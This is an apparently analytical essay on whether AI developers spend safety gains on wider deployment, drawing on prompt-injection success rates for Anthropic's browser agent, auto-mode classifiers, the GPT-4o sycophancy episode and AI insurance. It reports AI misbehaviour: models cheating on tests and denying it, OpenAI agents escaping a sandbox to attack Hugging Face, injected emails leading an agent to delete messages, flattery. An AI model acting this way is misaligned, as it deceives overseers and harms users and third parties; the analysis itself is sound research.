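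Market shares do not show a clear preference for either virtue. In Zou's June 2026 survey, far more Americans had ChatGPT than Claude as their main assistant, and OpenAI's latest models guess more than their main rivals do. Claude does much better in coding, where an agent that cheats can do more damage than one that gets a date wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic models hold the top seven places on Gray Swan's test. Market discipline would produce this pattern, but the tested models came out after the survey, and many people use ChatGPT because it is familiar or free. Causation could also run the other way, since a developer with many programmers as customers has more money and more complaints to learn from.

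The cheating results also give some support to the idea that closed models are worth their higher price. The four open models on Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. But two closed models cheated more often, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Keeping a model closed evidently doesn't make it honest, and customers who paid the higher price in 2025 had no such ranking to consult.

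OpenAI's own price list is more informative because the models come from the same developer. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra scores five points higher on the Intelligence Index, but it has a slightly higher hallucination rate, and its cheating rate is indistinguishable from Sol's. Astra may cost more to run. Still, OpenAI charges more for capability, while buyers of the cheaper model also get the lower cheating rate.

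Customers also had a serious failure to react to in July 2026. Faisal recounts that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July. Six weeks later it launched GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times the price of its predecessor, so the company evidently did not expect to need a discount to win back trust. Customers may have seen no reason to expect the same trouble in their own work, because the agents were taking an internal test.

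Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 4.1%, down from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. Customers may have pushed for this, but Anthropic also had its own reasons, since its research found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. If this holds generally, work to reduce cheating, which annoys customers, could also lower the risk of rare but severe failures. But customers cannot always see when a model cheats. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

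Many buyers look first at an overall ranking, which gives little weight to whether a model avoids guessing. In the October version of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) assigns 5% of the score to avoiding guesses and 10% to knowing the facts. If the score for avoiding guesses is 100 minus the hallucination rate, a model that cut its rate from 59% to 11% would gain about 2.4 points overall, or half the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

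A good test of whether buyers reward reliability would follow the same customers for months. It would compare models that are equally capable at those customers' own tasks and cost the same per finished job, with similar speed, data protection and support. It would also account for each developer's existing popularity and look at what happens after a change. For example, it could check whether a new version that guesses much less than the old one, but is no more capable, gains more customers than other new versions do. Researchers could also check whether spending moved away from the models that cheated most after Gray Swan's launch made the ranking public, though with only 20 models on the test, they would probably detect only a large shift. Random trials would give stronger evidence. A developer could offer some customers a version that abstains more often and see how many stay.

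### The cost of replacing a model

Buyers have many alternatives. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. On OpenRouter, the ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60% of the tokens, and none of them had existed in February. But OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch models easily, and most companies find switching harder.

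In October 2026, the technology publication VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). In the preceding 12 months, 47% of the companies had replaced the model inside a working system while keeping the rest of the application. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found the change almost effortless. In 45% of cases, the company either had to rework the application because performance fell or went back to the original model.

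The percentages are rough because VentureBeat's respondents choose to take part, and its June survey on managing AI agents had only 101, according to *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*. But the percentages fit what Pan and colleagues heard from teams that had tuned an agent to one model. PayPal now does less extra training to customise its models, partly because it has to repeat the work whenever a new model arrives.

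Switching costs protect a developer whose model fails after a customer has built on it. Suppose switching to another model costs $36,000 and the customer would use the new model for a year. Switching saves money only if the current model's extra failures cost more than $3,000 a month. The customer may also stay despite a known risk of a rare, large loss. If a rival model would remove a one-in-10,000 annual chance of losing $100 million, switching would save $10,000 a year on average, less than a third of its cost.

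Before the purchase, the same switching costs increase the penalty for faults. A buyer who expects to keep a model for a year has more reason to test it carefully than one who can leave tomorrow, and the developer loses more if the sale falls through. If a customer brings in $2,000 of profit a month, losing that customer costs the developer $2,000 over a month but $24,000 over a year. Lock-in therefore strengthens the penalty for faults that show up in a trial and weakens it for faults that appear later. Rare, severe failures nearly always appear later, because a trial is too short to reveal them.

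Customers can also reject a poor release by staying on the developer's previous model. This gives the developer a reason to make new versions at least as dependable as old ones, though it still earns revenue from the customers who stay on the old version. On Azure, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these companies still sent over 90% of their work to a single model, which suggests they were trying the others without depending on them.

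Buyers can also find it hard to know which supplier to punish for a failure. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, told VentureBeat that the software around a model, which gives it instructions and controls its tools, affects results more than the choice among leading models. A company whose agent deletes a database may reasonably blame its own software rather than the model's supplier.

### GPT-4o and its users

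Businesses and consumers reacted very differently to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Companies on Azure moved to it quickly after its release in May 2024. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of customers using the two previously most popular models fell immediately and steeply.

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Within days, users posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and supporting a decision to stop taking medication. Sam Altman admitted that the model's personality had become too flattering and annoying. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, about three days after completing the release.

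OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. Together with other changes, this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, the model did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead, partly because users had reacted well. Consumer demand, as measured by ratings, had helped cause a fault that the company fixed because of public ridicule.

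On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. The company said that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% in tests designed to provoke them. Many users complained angrily that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend or a source of emotional support. Within about a day OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it did. It removed the model again in February 2026, after announcing that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was still a great many people, and they protested again.

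The two protests pushed OpenAI in opposite directions. In April, customers made it withdraw a model that flattered too much. In August, customers who had been given a less flattering model demanded the old one, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, who could then opt out of part of a safety gain. The protesters were probably a minority of users in both cases, but they changed the company's decision within days.

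Businesses that built software on GPT-4o had less reason to join either protest. They could use a dated version that the April update did not change, and OpenAI kept selling them access to GPT-4o after removing it from ChatGPT in August. A company that uses a model to process invoices has little reason to miss its warm tone. But some businesses sell conversation. Role-play made up roughly 15% of the tokens on OpenRouter, and a companion app earns more when its users grow attached. Such a company may reject a more honest model because its customers would reject it.

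## What AI developers have done with safety gains

A developer's decisions are more direct evidence of what happens after a model becomes safer than its customers' purchases are. The fullest public record of such decisions concerns Anthropic's browser agent, which began as a small trial in August 2025 and became generally available about a year later. During that period, Anthropic published figures for how often attackers could take control of the agent.

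### A browser agent reaches more people

The agent, now called Claude in Chrome, reads web pages, clicks, types and fills in forms, using the accounts its user has logged in to. Its main weakness is prompt injection. In an early test, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes 123 tests of this kind, based on 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of the tests without special protection and in 11.2% with new safeguards.

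Anthropic opened the trial to 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of its paid plans. Claude asked permission before buying or publishing anything, and could not visit financial sites. Anthropic said it would widen access gradually as its safeguards improved, but first wanted the attack success rates "much closer to zero". It called the work urgent because other browser agents were already appearing. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such a product without complete protection.

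| Date | What Anthropic did | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Opened a trial to 1,000 Max subscribers | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opened it to all Max subscribers | 10.7% | 1.4% |
| Summer 2026 | Moved it from beta to general availability on all paid plans and let Claude approve its own actions | 16.7% | 0% (Opus 5), 0.3% (Fable 5) |
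| September 2026 | Released Fable 5.1, a more capable model | 0.09% (Fable 5) | 0% |

Each row compares two set-ups on the same test, but Anthropic kept changing the test, so the rows do not form a single trend. Claude Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025 appears twice, at 1.4% and at 16.7%. The second figure is higher because professional testers had supplied stronger attacks by the following summer. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company retired its original test once no attack in it worked against its newest models.

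Anthropic openly linked the wider access to its better defences. In November, it said the improvements had "informed our decision" to admit all Max subscribers, but warned that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk. At the general release, it said its defences "give us the confidence" to take that step. Anthropic also loosened the limits on the agent. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* explains that Claude may now open financial sites if the user agrees, and that in the main version of the product it approves its own lower-risk actions unless the user changes the setting.

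The zeros in the table are limited evidence of safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the September browser test used 110 scenarios, with attacks originally developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true rate could be as high as about 2.7% of scenarios by the rule of three. Real attackers also adapt. For coding tasks, Gray Swan trained a stronger automated attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. It got past Fable 5.1 and its injection filters in 12.8% of attempts, and at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic thinks this attacker had an advantage over real ones, who know less about the target and risk detection when they try repeatedly.

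A rate per attempt can also understate the danger to a user who faces repeated attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The 1.4% in Anthropic's November figures is for the same model.

### How much of the gain went on wider use

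The November figures allow a rough estimate of the offset share. If each user met one attack, the 1,000 people in the trial would face 107 successful attacks at a 10.7% success rate and 14 at 1.4%. With 5,000 users, the total at the lower rate would be 70, and Anthropic would have offset 60% of the gain by widening access. At about 7,600 users, the total would be back at 107. More Max subscribers than that may well have tried the extension, in which case the expected number of successful attacks rose even though each user was nearly eight times safer.

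Nobody outside the company knows how many people used the agent after November, or how often, so outsiders cannot tell whether the offset share was 20% or 2,000%. The estimate also assumes that attackers did not change their behaviour, but a product with more users is a more attractive target.

For the general release, the comparison with Fable 5 gives a larger margin. A fall from 16.7% to 0.3% would let use grow about 56-fold before the expected number of successful attacks returned to its old level. That margin shrinks if each successful attack does more damage, since an attacker who controls an agent on a bank's website can do more harm than one who can only delete emails. If the average damage rose fivefold, an 11-fold increase in use would return the total expected damage to its old level. The same calculation can't show how much of Opus 5's gain is offset by greater use or more damaging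 attacks, because its test result was zero, and zero multiplied by any number of users is still zero.

These estimates also attribute all the growth to the safety gain, although Anthropic planned from the start to widen access, and rival products gave it a reason to hurry. The company's statements suggest that the better defences mattered, but a company has reasons to say that its safety work made a product launch possible.

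The main evidence of customer demand is the controls Anthropic offers businesses for its browser agent. Administrators can restrict the agent to approved sites. It is off by default for organisations that have switched on settings for American health-privacy law, and Anthropic advises against using it on pages with regulated data. Customers have a reason to want such controls because Anthropic tells them they remain responsible for whatever Claude does in their browser.

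### Automatic checks instead of human approval

Dropping human supervision is a common sign that a developer has spent a safety gain, but the effect on safety depends on how well the humans were supervising. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, its programming agent. Instead of asking the user to approve actions one by one, the agent now sends them to a classifier that blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two reasons for the change: users had been approving 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

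To compare human approval with the classifier, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also grew careless, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

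The testers were not risking their own code, so they may have paid less attention than they would at work. But real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

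In the experiment, the number of dangerous commands that got through fell from 910 to 116. At business customers that adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). If the agent also attempted 25% more dangerous commands, another 29 would get through, offsetting about 4% of the gain. The agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel the whole gain.

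The 4% figure is probably too low, because users also give the agent more freedom. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four sessions at once and left one working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. An error can therefore go further before anyone sees it, though Claude does not necessarily do nine times as much work.

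Customers wanted this change. Nuro's engineers hated approving requests, but the company thought it was too dangerous to let them skip the checks. One engineer had already started building his own automatic filter when Anthropic released auto mode. Demand for safety therefore influenced which product the company used, as advocates of market discipline would expect, but customers liked the safer product because they could supervise it less.

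Some customers still supervise the work where a mistake would be worst. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he checks every action by hand when Claude is working on live infrastructure, and that he weighs the time saved against "how catastrophic that would be". Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so they may be unusually careful, but Kunsman is giving up speed to reduce the risk of a catastrophic mistake. Anthropic also takes some of the risk itself. At a public event, its staff told Willison (2026) that "almost every single person" at the company uses auto mode.

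If people approving a browser agent's actions are as inattentive as the coders in the experiment, their approval would stop about one in seven otherwise successful attacks, reducing a 16.7% success rate to 14.4%. With the success rate now at 0.3%, Anthropic gave up little protection by no longer requiring approval. Careful users lost more protection unless they switched manual approval back on.

OpenAI has a similar setting, called Auto-review, in its programming agent Codex. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. None succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. A Codex user who moved from full access to Auto-review could therefore do about three times as much work exposed to prompt injection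 before the expected number of successful attacks matched the number under full access.

The comparison between companies is less reliable, because Anthropic paid for the test and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards. Still, OpenAI was selling an agent with a considerable risk of prompt injection. OpenAI had conceded the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Neither company waited for the attack success rate to reach zero before giving its agent more freedom.

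### More powerful models behind filters

A developer can also spend a safety gain on capability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 9 June, introduced Fable 5 as more capable than any model the company had made generally available. Anthropic believed the model's hacking skills could cause serious damage if misused, so it added filters that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It set the filters to block too much rather than too little, "to release the model both safely and quickly". A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got the same model, under the name Mythos 5, with some of the filters removed.

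Better filters thus allowed Anthropic to release a model that it would otherwise have considered too dangerous to release, or would at least have released later. In Trammell's model, when k is above zero, a developer also holds back until safety work passes a threshold, and then accepts some risk. The release exposes the public to a new danger from whatever gets past the filters, though it also gives defenders a better tool.

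Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the September model as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. It was to cost about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. According to Anthropic, the new filters interrupted fewer harmless requests, and all users could now ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A filter that makes fewer mistakes need not be weaker, and Anthropic kept a wider safety margin than it had for Opus 5. But customers were pushing for less blocking, because they notice when a filter refuses legitimate work and not when it prevents an attack on somebody else.

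In the same system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour to "low rather than very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It released Fable 5.1 despite this higher estimate, and three weeks later it released Claude Opus 5.5 with the same rating. In those months the price fell and the agent became harder to hijack in a browser, both of which customers can appreciate, while the company's estimate of tail risk rose. The new rating partly reflects better information about dangers that already existed, so it does not prove that Anthropic had taken on more risk.

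The misuse filter that made Fable 5.1 safe enough to sell also made its users more vulnerable to injection attacks, because it handed some sessions to an older, weaker model. In the September browser test, with the injection defences switched off, 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came after a handover, although handovers made up only about 16% of the attempts. By this count, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time after a handover and 0.9% of the time without one.

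### Whether reliability has kept pace with capability

If developers were keeping their safety gains, reliability should improve at least as fast as capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. It assessed reliability separately from average accuracy, by measuring whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task, whether it copes when conditions change, and whether anyone can predict when it will fail.

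Agents with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. One always fails at the same 20%, so a company can learn to give those tasks to a person. The other fails at random, and if it does every task twice, it will succeed both times on only 64% of them. The company has to check everything the second agent does.

That study dates from February 2026, and later models have changed a great deal, though not always for the better. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. It declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. It was also more willing to say things it knew to be false when a business customer instructed it to and it judged the falsehood harmless.

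Resistance to prompt injection does not follow capability closely either. In the September browser test, with the injection defences off, attacks succeeded 2.64% of the time against Fable 5.1, 2.09% against Opus 5 and 0.28% against Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes the model as less capable than the company's Opus and Mythos models. Handovers to older models account for much of the difference, but even without them Fable 5.1's rate was about three times Sonnet 5's.

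Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model, released on 22 September, is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. It also got the best score of any model so far on the company's main alignment test. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model shows that, without the extra safeguards used in the company's products, it refused malicious requests from users less often than the other models compared. A business that leaves an agent unattended will notice if it stops deleting files, but has no particular reason to care how often it refuses malicious requests, because the victims would be other people.

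These results are consistent with a market in which developers work most on visible faults, but they don't show that customers are the reason. Researchers who study loss of control also worry about irreversible actions and attempts to exceed limits, so a developer might have worked on these problems even if no customers had complained.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

Several developers also held back in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35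 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI paused in September because containment failed, not because customers asked it to. The pause is weak evidence about what the company does with safety gains, because it followed bad news and both sides of the dispute would have predicted it. In Trammell's model, a developer that discovers its systems are less safe than it thought will also cut back, then go faster again once it has fixed the problem.

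Anthropic's delay is better evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, in order to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. A company concerned only with sales would not obviously accept these delays, and Amodei did not present them as a way to win customers.

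Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It is applying a fixed standard to itself, so better filters will lead to another release, as they did with Fable 5. The risk may end up lower than if Anthropic had released the new models immediately, but the company has said in advance that it will use the next safety gain to release a model.

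The cost of this restraint is hard to estimate. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay, during which smaller-scale research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The commercial cost could be much larger, because a rival that releases a better model in those six weeks may win customers who then find it expensive to switch back. The hold on releases costs Anthropic nothing until it has another model ready to sell. Its newest, Fable 5.2, had been on the market for three weeks when Amodei announced the hold.

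Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), counted that model, released on 18 November, as Google DeepMind's fourth in seven weeks. Anthropic, the company most publicly in favour of slowing down, was not much slower. It made three releases in seven weeks, even after calling in September for developers to pace themselves. Opus 5.5 was the first release after that call. Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, followed by 8 October. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes that launch as bringing lower prices, faster performance and improved safety together. Anthropic announced the third release on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

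The number of releases is a crude measure of risk, since a small, cheap model adds less danger than a new frontier model, and several of these models may have finished training months earlier. But the count shows that Anthropic kept competing on capability and price through the autumn, and that it began holding back only after a new model was on sale.

### The release date nobody sees

None of these cases shows how much of their safety gains developers keep, because that depends on what would have happened without the gains. Suppose a developer installs a better filter in July and releases a model in August. It kept the whole gain if it would have released the model in August anyway, but if it would otherwise have waited until December, it spent the gain on releasing four months earlier. The public sees the same filter and launch either way.

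Developers also choose what to publish. A company that reports how well its agent resists attacks has usually made progress, and it can replace a test, for good reasons or bad, when the results stop being interesting. This account draws most heavily on Anthropic because it publishes unusually detailed figures, and a developer that spends more of its gains may publish less. But public cases probably understate restraint, because outsiders don't see the models that companies quietly decided not to release.

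The most useful internal records would be release plans written before a company knew the result of a safety test, alongside the plans it adopted afterwards. Minutes of release meetings could show whether anyone cited the new safety results, a rival's launch or a customer's complaint. Sales records could show which contracts depended on a safeguard. Calculating an offset share would also require the number of users, how much work they gave the system, and how many attacks or accidents occurred before and after. The independent evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could ask for these records.

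A developer could also make the comparison easier by recording a model's planned release date and limits before each major safety test. It would be spending its gains if good results regularly brought the date forward while bad results left it unchanged, and keeping them if bad results delayed the release while good ones changed nothing.

Anthropic may already have the data for a smaller study of this kind. On 14 August it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans, but left it optional on Enterprise plans for the time being. The company could measure how the amount of work, the length of unattended sessions and the number of harmful actions changed in each group over the following weeks. It would need to compare these changes rather than totals, because Enterprise customers are larger and more cautious. The result would show how much users offset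 a safety gain by supervising less, but not what Anthropic would have released without that gain.

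## Insurance: what insurers price, require and exclude

An insurer that charges clients according to their risk will charge a client more if its risk goes back up. The insurer doesn't need to know why a developer released a model early to do this. Insurance could therefore put a price on a safety gain every year, including years when nothing goes wrong.

### How a premium could reward safety

Suppose a company uses an AI agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. An insurer that covers the whole loss would expect to pay out $100,000 a year, and would charge somewhat more to cover its costs. If a safer agent halves the chance of a loss, expected claims fall to $50,000 a year, and competition between insurers could take up to $50,000 off the premium. If the company then gives the agent twice as much work, expected claims return to $100,000 and the premium should rise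 again. The company may still decide that the extra work is worth it, but it would pay a higher premium for using up the safety gain.

Insurers can also set conditions, such as refusing to cover an agent that moves money without a person's approval. They can inspect a system before selling the policy and while the policy is in force. They also collect records of losses. An insurer with 1,000 such clients sees about ten losses a year, and can start to learn which models and controls are associated with fewer losses.

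Insurance also gives the client less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. If the company above paid a flat premium, choosing the safer agent would not lower its insurance bill. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only where insurers' pricing, inspections and safety research prevent more harm than moral hazard adds.

The policyholder is usually the company that uses the AI, so a discount reaches the developer indirectly, through extra sales or a higher price. As in Tsoy's model, bargaining would leave the developer with only a share of the saving. A developer with its own policy would get the discount directly. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, technology errors and omissions policies, which cover faulty products and services, are designed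 for companies that supply AI, not companies that deploy it.

The premium discount for safety reflects only losses up to the policy's limit. Suppose the same agent also has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. That risk costs an average of $1 million a year, ten times as much as the ordinary accident. But a policy capped at $10 million would pay only $10 million of that loss, so the insurer expects to pay only $1,000 a year for it. Halving the risk would prevent $500,000 of expected damage a year but take only $500 off the premium. If the policy excluded such losses, there would be no discount.

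### What general policies leave out

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, and insurers covered AI-related losses under wording written for other risks. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this "silent AI" period is ending. Older policies may still carry most of the risk from AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts their share at more than 90% of insurers' exposure, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Insurers cannot offer lower premiums for safer AI if they have not noticed that their policies cover it.

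In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, when generative AI is the source. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

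The one-sentence exclusion in CG 40 48 removes cover for such injury "arising out of" generative AI (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025). The definition of generative AI includes any system that learns from data and can create content or responses. The exclusion applies however safe the model is, so a company that switches to a safer one regains none of its cover.

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and managers of other people's money. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the exclusion applies to the use and development of AI, and even to a client's failure to spot AI-made content from someone else. Nobody yet knew in July how many insurers were using Verisk's forms. In August, *Protecting Your Organization from AI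 Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) described insurers rapidly adding sweeping exclusions to renewals of cyber, professional and general liability cover. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported that by October John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, was warning that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

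Insurers have good reason to be wary of AI risk, because one fault in a widely used model could cause losses for many clients at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with an independent 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. It can expect about ten losses a year and will almost never see more than 20, so it can hold enough money to cover them. If all 1,000 clients instead use the same model, with a 1% chance per year of a fault that hits them all, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer would typically pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion. Lyons also points out that insurers have little loss history from which to price AI risk.

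Exclusions could improve safety by giving companies more reason to choose safer models, since a company without cover bears its own losses. But this only works if the company knows it has lost its cover. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells AI risk evidence to insurers, thinks most companies do not know they have lost it.

### Specialist policies

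Some insurers sell cover for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats with 26 policies and exclusions, using mainly public descriptions. Sellers claimed to cover the threat in 53% of the cases where the market had any visible position. That figure is an upper bound, because the actual contracts can be much narrower than advertised.

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold aiSure since 2018. It covers AI suppliers' liability if their systems fall short of the performance they guaranteed to customers. Armilla, an agency whose policies are backed by other insurers, sells AI liability cover with limits of up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also certifies AI agents, advertises limits of up to $50 million. Rosanes reports that AIUC's own study, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describes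 a severe scenario with direct losses of about $100 billion, 2,000 times AIUC's limit.

| Risk | Cover in 2026 | Scope for a safer system to pay less |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Eight specialist products claim to cover them | Good, since losses are frequent and mostly separate |
| Falling accuracy as real-world data changes | Munich Re and Armilla | Good, since both sides can measure performance |
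| Agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out | No product clearly covers or excludes the combination | Little, since public products do not seem to price how a client sets up its agent |
| One model failing at many companies together | No product covers the combined losses across insurers' clients | None |
| War-like acts, nuclear harm, collapse of critical infrastructure | Existing policies almost certainly exclude them | None |

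The first four rows draw on Leung and colleagues and the last on Trout. The final column is an inference from the cover available. Insurers are most willing to cover the failures that customers already notice and punish. The third row is an exception worth fixing, because its combination of three features lets prompt injection steal data. A company can remove the danger by removing any one of them, and an insurer could easily ask whether it has.

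The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance research body, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. Over 90% said they wanted protection against AI risks, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These answers are hypothetical, and Carrier Management (2025) notes that the most willing buyers were heavy users of AI and companies that had already had serious incidents.

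That pattern can remove the reward for safety, much as the best cars leave the market in Akerlof's model of used-car sales. Suppose half of all companies have a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss and half have a 3% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge about $200,000 a year. That is twice what the safer companies expect to lose, so many of them will decline, and the premium will then rise towards $300,000. To keep its safer clients, the insurer needs a way to identify them.

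### What happened in cyber insurance

Insurers have faced this problem before with hacking. Older policies turned out to cover cyberattacks, which insurers had not priced in. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, Lloyd's of London made its insurers state whether their property policies covered such attacks. Separate cyber policies were already on sale by then, and insurers could charge less for them to clients with good security.

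For years, many insurers did little to tie the price of cyber cover to a client's security. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Sasha Romanosky and three co-authors studied more than 200 policies filed with American state regulators. Many insurers charged a flat rate or based the price on the client's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted the price for the client's answers to security questions.

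Insurers also learned less from claims than one might expect. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. After a breach, lawyers often took charge of the technical investigation and discouraged written reports, in case a court ordered the client to disclose them. The insurer could then pay for a loss without learning what had caused it. Lawyers have the same reason for caution after an AI failure, since a record of what went wrong would help anyone who sued.

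A wave of ransomware claims led insurers to raise prices and increasingly demand basic protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. Marsh reported that American cyber insurance prices rose 130% in the last quarter of 2021 compared with a year earlier. Sophos, which sells such protections, surveyed 5,000 technology and security staff in 2024. Among organisations with a cyber policy, 97% had improved their defences to help their insurance position. Of these, 76% said it had helped them qualify for cover, 67% that it had brought a better price and 30% better terms.

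Insurance did give companies a financial reason to improve security in this case, although we can't tell from survey answers how much safer the clients became. The required measures were not always the most useful ones. *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), by Marsh's parent company, Marsh McLennan, compared clients' security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by turning off features they didn't need, were more than five times less likely to have had an incident. Companies that used the second proof of identity were only 1.4 times less likely. Well-run companies probably differ in other ways too, but an insurer that sets its conditions before studying its losses may reward the wrong measures.

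That danger may be greater for AI. Kenneally told Hinton that standard cyber controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally sells an alternative to those controls, so the figure may be biased, but a login check plausibly does little to stop an agent from inventing a refund policy.

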